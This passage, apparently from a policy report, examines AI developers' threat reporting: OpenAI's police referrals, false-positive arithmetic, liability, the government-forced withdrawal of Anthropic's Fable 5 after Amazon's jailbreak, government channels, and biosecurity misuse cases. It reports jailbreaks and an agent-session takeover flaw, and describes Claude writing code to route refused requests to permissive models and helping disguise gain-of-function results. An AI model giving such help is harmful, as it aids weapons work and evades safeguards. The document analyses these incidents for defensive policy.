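OpenAI's figure of over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026 is hard to interpret without more detail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. A rise from 20 referrals would suggest that Tumbler Ridge had greatly changed the company's practice, while a rise from 180 would suggest little change. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that OpenAI didn't separate threats against particular people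 from broader plots, or give the number of arrests and charges.

The most useful missing figure is the share of referrals that the police considered worth making after looking into them. The police may not always share this, but a developer can ask for the feedback when it sets up its police contact. It could also publish the typical time from flag to referral, which it can measure without their help.

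OpenAI apparently now contacts the police far more often than the police make emergency requests to it for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten in the previous half-year, and the company disclosed data in response to only one of them.

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* probably describes the same case. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded the places she often went. He was arrested after OpenAI reported him, and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.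 The other case, in Brazil, can't be among the 200 referrals because the Brazilian police received the information in June.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months. It hasn't committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans.

### The arrest in Brazil

The Brazilian case shows how a referral works when the user lives far from the developer. A 36-year-old man in rural Espírito Santo state used ChatGPT as a kind of diary. According to the police, he wrote that he intended to hire a gunman to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. He also mentioned attacks on schools, churches and public officials.

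OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to a cybercrime laboratory at Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The laboratory sent it to the state police. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports that the state police received it on 16 June. The messages gave 20 June as the date of the planned crime, and officers arrested the man on 19 June as he left work.

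The state police needed three days. Nobody has published how long the earlier steps took, although Rijo mentions that the man had been discussing his plans for two months. If any of the three organisations earlier in the chain had held the information for another five days, it would have reached the state police after the date had passed. A developer can measure its own part of this delay and ask the FBI about the rest.

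The man admitted writing to ChatGPT but denied that he meant to kill his son. The police seized his phone to find out whether he had tried to hire anyone. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

If that is right, the objection is serious. The same sentence can mean different things depending on what came before it. A user may have asked for a crime story, or the model may have encouraged a fantasy with its questions. ChatGPT's answers could equally strengthen the case against the man, for instance if it urged him to get help and he went back to discussing the price of a gunman. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts in Brazil have questioned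 the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine the whole conversation.

Where the law allows it, a developer should send the police both sides of the relevant exchanges, with timestamps, and keep the rest in case a court requests it. It should also tell the police what it doesn't know, such as whether anyone else uses the account. In an emergency, it can send the essentials first and the full exchanges within hours.

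### How many harmless users get reported

Real plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system will report many harmless people. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and in a year 100 of them discuss a real plan to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the developer reports only users who have stated a target, a means and a time. It catches 20 of the 100 plotters, because most don't state all three, and wrongly reports one harmless user in a million. Under a looser threshold, the developer reports anyone who shows a worrying pattern. It catches 60 plotters but wrongly reports one harmless user in 50,000.

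| Invented example, one year | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real plotters reported | 20 | 60 |
| Real plotters missed | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless users reported | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmless users reported for each real plotter | 5 | about 33 |

Under the looser threshold, 99.998 percent of harmless users are still not reported, yet about 97 percent of the reports are mistaken. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 40 more plotters but adds 1,900 mistaken reports, or about 48 for each extra plotter. If there were only ten plotters instead of 100, the developer would report ten times as many harmless people for each plotter caught: 50 under the strict threshold and about 333 under the loose one.

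Whether reporting one more plotter justifies 48 mistaken reports depends partly on what the police do with them. A good chance of preventing a massacre might justify 48 short conversations at the door, but 48 armed raids would probably injure somebody. Reporting also does less good if the police can't act on the reports, or if they get so many that they stop reading them carefully, as happened with reports of child abuse material.

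A developer with enough investigators can reduce this tradeoff by investigating users before reporting them. Suppose they investigate all 2,060 people caught by the loose threshold, clearing 90 percent of the harmless users and mistakenly clearing 10 percent of the plotters. The developer then reports 54 plotters and 200 harmless users, or fewer than four harmless users for each plotter. That ratio is better than the strict threshold's, and the developer reports almost three times as many plotters. At 12 hours a case, as in the earlier staffing example, the work would take about 25,000 hours a year and require 18 full-time investigators.

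The example simplifies a good deal. Some of the "harmless" users are in severe distress and might benefit if somebody checked on them. Others may have meant what they wrote and later changed their minds. No developer knows how many of its users are real plotters, so it can't calculate these ratios for its own service without following up on its referrals.

### The arguments for and against reporting more

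The case for reporting is that the stakes are high and the police can find out little by themselves. A friend or a teacher may see one warning sign, but a chatbot company may hold months of a person's messages about an attack. California's courts have imposed a related duty on psychotherapists since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976. A therapist who concludes that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The analogy is limited because a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only text from a stranger.

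Privacy is the main argument against reporting. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they have no wish to act on. If they expect the police to read those thoughts, some may stop asking for help, and the model can't then calm them down or direct them to a crisis line. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the conversations people avoid.

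Mistaken police visits also do harm. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, the law firm that now represents the victims, OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The general concern is reasonable, because a frightened or mentally ill teenager may react badly to the police, although the remark sounds callous after eight deaths. A developer can reduce the danger by telling the police how uncertain it is and whether the user seems to be in crisis, so that they can consider sending someone trained to respond to a crisis.

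Looking for threats may also create liability. A company that flags a user, reviews the account and decides against a referral has produced the evidence for a lawsuit, while one that never reads its users' conversations can plead ignorance. 정 calls this a paradox, because a company that looked may bear more responsibility than one that didn't. In South Korea, 정 explains, a company may have to defend itself under privacy law if it hands over a conversation, and may face a negligence claim if it doesn't.

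But not knowing about the threat would not have protected OpenAI completely. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product that accepted and reinforced violent thinking, and they could bring that claim against a company that had never flagged anyone. A developer that stopped looking for threats would also lose its chance to prevent attacks, and would have trouble explaining to a jury why it chose to stop.

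### The lawsuits

The family of a 12-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. At the end of April, families of the dead and injured filed seven cases in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2026). Their Canadian lawyers told Barrie 360 that they chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and the estates of murdered children can't claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia.

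Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed the 30 cases in September. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Eby blamed OpenAI for the lawsuits and called it inexcusable that the company had walked away from mediation. Kwon said that OpenAI would continue to engage with the legal process in good faith.

The province had hired lawyers in July (Government of British Columbia, 2026). On 21 September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026). British Columbia wants OpenAI and Altman to repay what it spent recovering from the attack. It also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to improve how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. The order could matter more to other developers than the money, because a judge would have to consider what an adequate procedure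 looks like.

The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who weren't its customers, that the conversations were specific enough to trigger it, and that a report would probably have prevented the attack. The last may be the hardest to prove, because the police already knew the attacker. OpenAI says in its defence that the account didn't meet its threshold, but the company set that threshold itself, and a court can decide that it was too high.

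Florida also sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

### Proposals for a legal duty to report

When Altman apologised in April 2026, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a threat it had found. A joint task force of two federal departments was reviewing how AI companies report threats and expected to make preliminary recommendations by the summer. The government had also introduced a bill to help the police obtain data from foreign companies, but the bill would not require those companies to volunteer information. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said that OpenAI's promises did "not go far enough"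 and that he had not ruled out any option. In September, Sharma was still calling for national safeguards (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, would rather require companies to report violent threats than let them regulate themselves. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are the ones who make money from them. OpenAI's new criteria illustrate the problem with self-regulation, since the company adopted them voluntarily and can withdraw them without asking anyone.

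A legislature that wants such a duty has to choose a threshold, and the penalties will affect how companies apply it. If a company pays a large fine for every missed plot and nothing for a mistaken report, it will report almost anyone who sounds angry, and the police will get the flood of poor reports described above. A law could discourage this by requiring a human review and a minimum amount of context before each report. It could also protect companies that honestly misjudge whether to report, and require all companies to publish how many of their reports the police found useful.

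The law would also have to deal with companies that avoid looking for threats, since a duty to report only the threats they know about gives them a reason not to look. The American rules on child abuse material have the same weakness. Requiring every developer to search private conversations for violent intent would address this, but it would seriously intrude on users' privacy, and American courts might then treat the searches as government searches. A narrower rule could require the largest developers to have a written referral procedure, trained reviewers and a contact the police can reach at night, and let an outside inspector check a sample of the cases they decided not to report.

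## Opening channels to security agencies and other developers

The police can deal with one violent user, but they can do little about a foreign intelligence service or a flaw in a model's safeguards. For those, a developer needs contacts at security agencies and other AI companies. In the cases with known dates, these contacts took between about seven months and almost two years to set up. They don't guarantee a good outcome, since Anthropic had many in June 2026 when the US government forced it to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

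### What a working channel consists of

Suppose an investigator at an AI developer finds, on a Friday night, a group of accounts using the model inside a power company's network. The investigator needs the name and number of a security agency official who will answer, and of a deputy in case that official is away or has changed jobs. The agency needs the same contacts at the developer.

Both contacts need the authority to speak for their organisations. The developer's contact should be able to promise, without waiting for the chief executive, that the company will preserve certain logs or block certain requests. The official should know what the government wants and which other agencies agree. Otherwise a developer can agree on a plan with one department and then have another contradict it.

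An encrypted mailbox or portal is secure enough for most cases. Classified information requires approved rooms and networks, and staff with a security clearance (government permission to see such information). An investigator without a clearance can still send an agency anything the law allows, but the agency may be unable to reply that, for example, it already knows who runs a server the investigator reported. Agencies can write an unclassified version of what they know, but this takes time and may remove the detail that would persuade a developer to act.

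An agreed format also saves time. A warning should state what happened and when, list the indicators of compromise, and explain how sure the developer is and what it has already done. It should also carry a label showing how widely the recipient may share it. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, in which red restricts a message to the people who received it and clear allows anyone to publish it. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has a playbook for voluntary reports about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them (CISA, 2025), but it might not cover fraud committed with a model that hasn't been compromised.

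Past dealings help each side judge the other. An official who has received ten accurate warnings from a company will probably trust the eleventh. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that organisations with tested procedures and existing relationships respond better than those that build them under pressure. The forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, offers no measurements, but its claim is easy to believe after the events of June.

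### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group in Project Glasswing, a trusted access programme that gives vetted users abilities the developer blocks for everyone else. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

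A source close to Anthropic told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had told government officials about Fable's release several times in advance and that they had not objected. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

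Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the company promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked the company for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials.

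Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two officials told Cai and Haslett that he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". The two sides also disagree about when the conversation started. An official described hours of trying to persuade the company, beginning early that day. A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that Anthropic offered other leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

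Over three calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, but he did not persuade Bessent or the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had checked Amazon's findings. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" in the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

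Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick did give a general reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. That reason explained the government's fear but did not identify a flaw that Anthropic's engineers could fix.

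Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

### The government's reasons and the critics' reading

Officials gave several reasons, and the jailbreak may not have been the main one. In *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking, whom Axios did not identify as an official, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had paused access or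 moved to fix the problem. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Trust had been falling before the release. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some outlets named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to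 concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source for a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already got into Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was out of proportion. The researchers had found weaknesses by asking the sort of questions network defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

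Other critics objected to the procedure. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often done this for chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Export lawyers also doubted whether the law covers a model that people use over the internet without receiving a copy. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The government hasn't published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's.

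Anthropic's later tests support the critics on the technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. These results come from the company whose product was at stake, though the government could easily repeat the test. They suggest that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, but they don't rule out that someone could have pushed the same technique further.

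### What the two sides agreed

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

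Anthropic will give designated agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. It is also setting up a team to watch the jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It has trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though this also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

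Lutnick wrote that the agreement covers "any malicious activity", while Anthropic wrote of significant patterns. This difference will determine how much work the agreement creates. A company that bans about 63,000 accounts a day could send an agency more reports than it can handle if it took Lutnick's wording literally. Neither side has published a threshold for reporting.

Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Raters score a jailbreak on four questions:

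- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the rating is 0. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

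By Anthropic's figures, Amazon's jailbreak would also rate 0, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. That result favors Anthropic, which proposed the scale after losing an argument on this point. It also exposes a weakness in the scale, because the first score will be too low if a tester demonstrates a powerful technique on a few easy targets and stops there. Raters can correct for this by raising the level, but the draft doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute between a developer and a government over whether to raise it.

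### Would an earlier channel have helped?

Anthropic and the government apparently had no agreed procedure for a jailbreak discovered after a release, though they had plenty of contact before 12 June. They had worked together on testing for nearly two years, and for most of the spring they had discussed the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the order against Anthropic.

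Such a procedure could have required the government to send Amazon's report in writing, and Anthropic to run the same prompts on older models that evening. It could have named a deputy whom officials would accept in Amodei's absence. It could also have included a step short of removing Fable, such as a weekend block on all requests to search code for weaknesses. Customers would have disliked this, but far less than losing the model for 18 days.

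The channel would probably have shortened the crisis, but there is much less reason to think it would have prevented one. No procedure would have resolved the dispute over who should have Mythos. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and no procedure would have satisfied them either, because no developer knows how to build such safeguards. If the NSA was already pressing for controls before the launch, a better contact list might only have delayed them.

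Whoever was right, a developer should decide before a release which features it would switch off at a government's request, what evidence it would require, and who can give the order while the chief executive is travelling.

### How long official channels take

| Channel | First known date | Working by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the UK institute | November 2023, institute launched | June 2024, test before a Claude release | 7 months |
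| Testing agreements with the US institute | November 2023, institute announced | August 2024, agreements signed | 10 months |
| Nuclear classifier | April 2024, first tests | August 2025, classifier announced | 16 months |
| Sharing agreement among developers | July 2023, forum launched | March 2025, agreement signed | 20 months |
| Top Secret clearance for one employee | Application | Decision | About 8 months |

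A company can get security clearances only if a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance sponsors it, normally because a contract requires access to secrets. The government then examines the company's ownership, including any foreign investors, and clears its senior managers. This process, called facility clearance, commonly takes six months to a year. Employees who will handle secrets also need personal clearances, which generally only US citizens can get. In late 2024, the fastest 90 percent of contractors' applications took an average of about eight months for Top Secret and four and a half months for Secret. These averages change from quarter to quarter, and the slowest tenth of applications take longer.

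Hiring former officials is quicker because the government can usually reactivate a clearance that ended less than two years ago without a full new investigation. The company still needs a sponsor, so a developer that wants cleared investigators next summer should be looking for one now.

The testing agreements took less time, partly because most of this work doesn't involve secrets. Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The American institute, since renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024 and published its first joint results with the British institute in November. Both institutes were new and had to hire staff first, so a developer approaching them today might not wait as long.

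Once such a channel exists, it can work quickly. In 2025 CAISI found a way for an attacker to take over the computer session of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser for its user. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day. The agency had found the flaw itself and could show the engineers how to reproduce it. Anthropic's engineers say they didn't get this kind of information in the first hours of the Fable dispute.

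Nuclear weapons required a closer relationship because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic's staff could not lawfully compile a list of the facts a bomb-maker would need, so they couldn't tell whether Claude was revealing any of them. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing a Claude model in a Top Secret environment. After about a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial conversations and build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones about power stations, medicine or history.

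In a test on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95 percent of the weapons questions and flagged no harmless ones. It did worse on real traffic, where it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on Claude. The 16 months exclude the time spent arranging the first test, because neither side has published when they first made contact. If a developer discovered today that its model could help design a nuclear weapon, it would have to withhold the model or block nuclear subjects broadly while it went through the same steps.

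### Warnings between developers

Someone banned by OpenAI can open a Claude account the same day, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so developers have good reason to warn each other. Their main arrangement for severe risks is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, signed by all its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement stems from a July 2023 mandate and involved a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections.

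The members may share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as an attacker's identity; and dangerous capabilities. Recipients can use it only to improve safety and security, and only for listed purposes, including building classifiers and preparing for incidents. For instance, OpenAI can't use a warning from Google to improve a product that competes with Google's. These limits keep an exchange within antitrust rules and make lawyers more willing to approve it. The narrow scope excludes most fraud and propaganda, so developers need separate arrangements for those.

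Before the agreement, the forum had already given researchers at other member companies early notice of several jailbreaks that Anthropic was about to publish and of OpenAI's threat reports. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. It does not give the number of warnings, their delivery times or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. Until it does, an offender can avoid the arrangement by using a model from a company that hasn't joined.

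The best-documented case of one company's warning helping another is Amazon's report on Fable. Anthropic built a classifier against the reported technique within three weeks. The case also shows that the recipient of a warning has little control over who else hears about the flaw. Amazon had found the flaw itself, so restrictions on how members use each other's information would hardly have stopped it from telling the White House. Amazon was also an investor in Anthropic, one of its cloud providers and a competitor. A developer setting up such a channel should ask each partner for some notice before the partner takes a finding to a government, except in an emergency.

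Earlier warnings led to less dramatic outcomes, as when Microsoft and OpenAI worked together to cut off state-linked groups in 2024, and when Anthropic found North Korean remote workers with its partners' help.

The US government proposed a larger exchange, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Banking, electricity and other industries have had such centres for decades. A member sends in details of an attack, and the centre can remove the member's name and warn the others. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that more than six months after the plan, the government and industry were still discussing the idea, with no completion date.

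In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the information technology industry's existing information-sharing centre argued that the government should build on centres like itself. It has an obvious interest in this, but it already has the members, contracts and staff that a new centre would spend its first year acquiring. A developer can join an existing centre now and move later. The June 2026 executive order added another body, a clearinghouse for software weaknesses led by the Treasury. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the order allowed 30 days to set it up, so it was not due until almost three weeks after Fable went offline.

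### When a channel breaks

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In February 2026 the Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government had never applied to an American business. Anthropic is challenging it in court.

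Such an order also affects agencies that were not involved in the dispute. An official who wants to keep talking to a blacklisted company has to consider how superiors will see it, and a cleared employee may lose the contract that their clearance depends on. Some contacts evidently survived, because Anthropic was discussing Mythos with security agencies two months later and helped shape the June executive order. But its relationship with the Pentagon had still not recovered by the autumn. In October, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, considered Anthropic's return out of the question.

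A developer can't protect itself completely from such disputes, but it can avoid depending on one office. If its only contact for hacking cases is at the Pentagon, a contract dispute will leave it with nobody to call. A developer that also has contacts at CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department and an allied government is unlikely to lose them all at the same time. Keeping investigators out of contract negotiations also helps, so that officials don't associate them with the dispute.

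### When a channel binds

A channel can also give a government influence over what a developer does next. Suppose a developer's model finds a weakness in the cryptography that protects bank payments and private messages, and the developer tells the NSA. The agency might ask the developer to pause this research or restrict it to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

The developer could refuse the pause but restrict access to the finding and add safeguards to stop its models from helping people develop new attacks. That would give the agency part of what it wanted and leave the developer in control of its research.

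The NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it may have reasons for keeping a weakness secret which users of the affected software don't share. It also has a good reason for caution, since publishing an attack before anyone has a defence would help criminals. But waiting is also risky, because somebody in another country may find the same weakness in the meantime.

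A developer should settle the terms before it hands over a finding of this kind. It could tell the agency that it will also inform the maintainers of the affected software by a specific date, unless both sides agree to wait. After the developer has shared the finding with the agency alone, the agency has less reason to accept a deadline.

### Users and other governments

The commitment to report malicious activity worries people who have done nothing wrong, because they can't tell what counts as malicious. Someone testing the security of their own company's network may look malicious to a classifier. Disclosure law limits what Anthropic can hand over, but users don't know how the company and the government interpret the commitment. Without revealing how it detects such activity, Anthropic could publish its definition, count these reports separately from its responses to legal demands, and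 leave out names and conversations when a technical indicator is enough.

Foreign customers worry that Washington can switch off a service they depend on. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The same essay contrasts the order with a memorandum the administration had issued a week earlier, which directed that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The order made Anthropic cut off allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. As written, it even barred the British institute that had helped test Fable.

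The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, and Sam Altman said the process was not "optimal". American developers must obey American law, so their promises of independence will only partly reassure foreign customers.

The developer can still help other countries. If an attack targets a German hospital, for example, the developer should be able to warn Germany's cybersecurity agency directly, without waiting for an American agency to pass the message on. It needs to arrange this beforehand and tell its American contacts that it will send such warnings. Otherwise, an agency that wants to keep watching the attacker may ask the developer to stay silent, and the investigator on duty will have to decide alone whether the hospital gets a warning.

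## Bringing in biosecurity expertise

Biological misuse rarely leaves evidence as plain as a stolen password or a hostile server, which a developer can point to when it warns a hospital about a break-in. A scientist who asks how a virus escapes the immune system may be working on a vaccine or on a more dangerous virus, and would ask much the same question in either case. Even the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 draws the line by purpose, letting countries keep dangerous microbes for peaceful research but banning them as weapons.

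A reviewer therefore has to infer the purpose from context, such as who employs the scientist, who pays for the work, and how the requests build on each other over weeks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, gives a similar list from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who would also look at the scientist's publications and at other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Asking the scientist about the purpose might not help, because the scientist may not know it. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

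### The five cases Anthropic published

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company is the only source for these cases. It names no institutions or countries and does not say that any of the scientists intended harm. All five cases involved people who evaded its ban on use from certain regions.

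The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the proposal, Anthropic's staff still judged that the topic and the institution together justified an investigation.

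Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed government authorities and the affected AI labs. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

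Claude's actions after the ban are more worrying than the original request. The operator changed the platform to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of the code for this change, because the operator had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit the text of the chikungunya results, which now described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function. A request to polish a scientific text looks harmless by itself, but a virologist who had read the grant application would have a much better chance of recognising the project.

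The second case concerned a researcher studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The account used American servers and a private email service with an automatically generated username. Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data and writing. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, but the researcher could still do it on two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. A specialist had to estimate how much the help mattered and whether the researcher's group could carry out its plan. Anthropic concluded that the help was mostly clerical, that the plan was at a very early stage, and that the group probably had physical samples of the virus, and it banned the account.

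In the third case, a customer of a reseller relay had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The relay's logins came through proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. The classifier let the work through because the application aimed to weaken a virus. The specialist had to recognise that anyone who knows which gene's removal weakens a virus also knows which gene to keep. Anthropic banned the relay's account.

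The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with the stated goal of developing painkillers and antidepressants. Some of those molecules act on targets that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic learned from what the users shared that both projects had state support. Its specialists had to weigh that support, the export controls on related toxins and the deliberate vagueness against a plausible medical purpose, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results.

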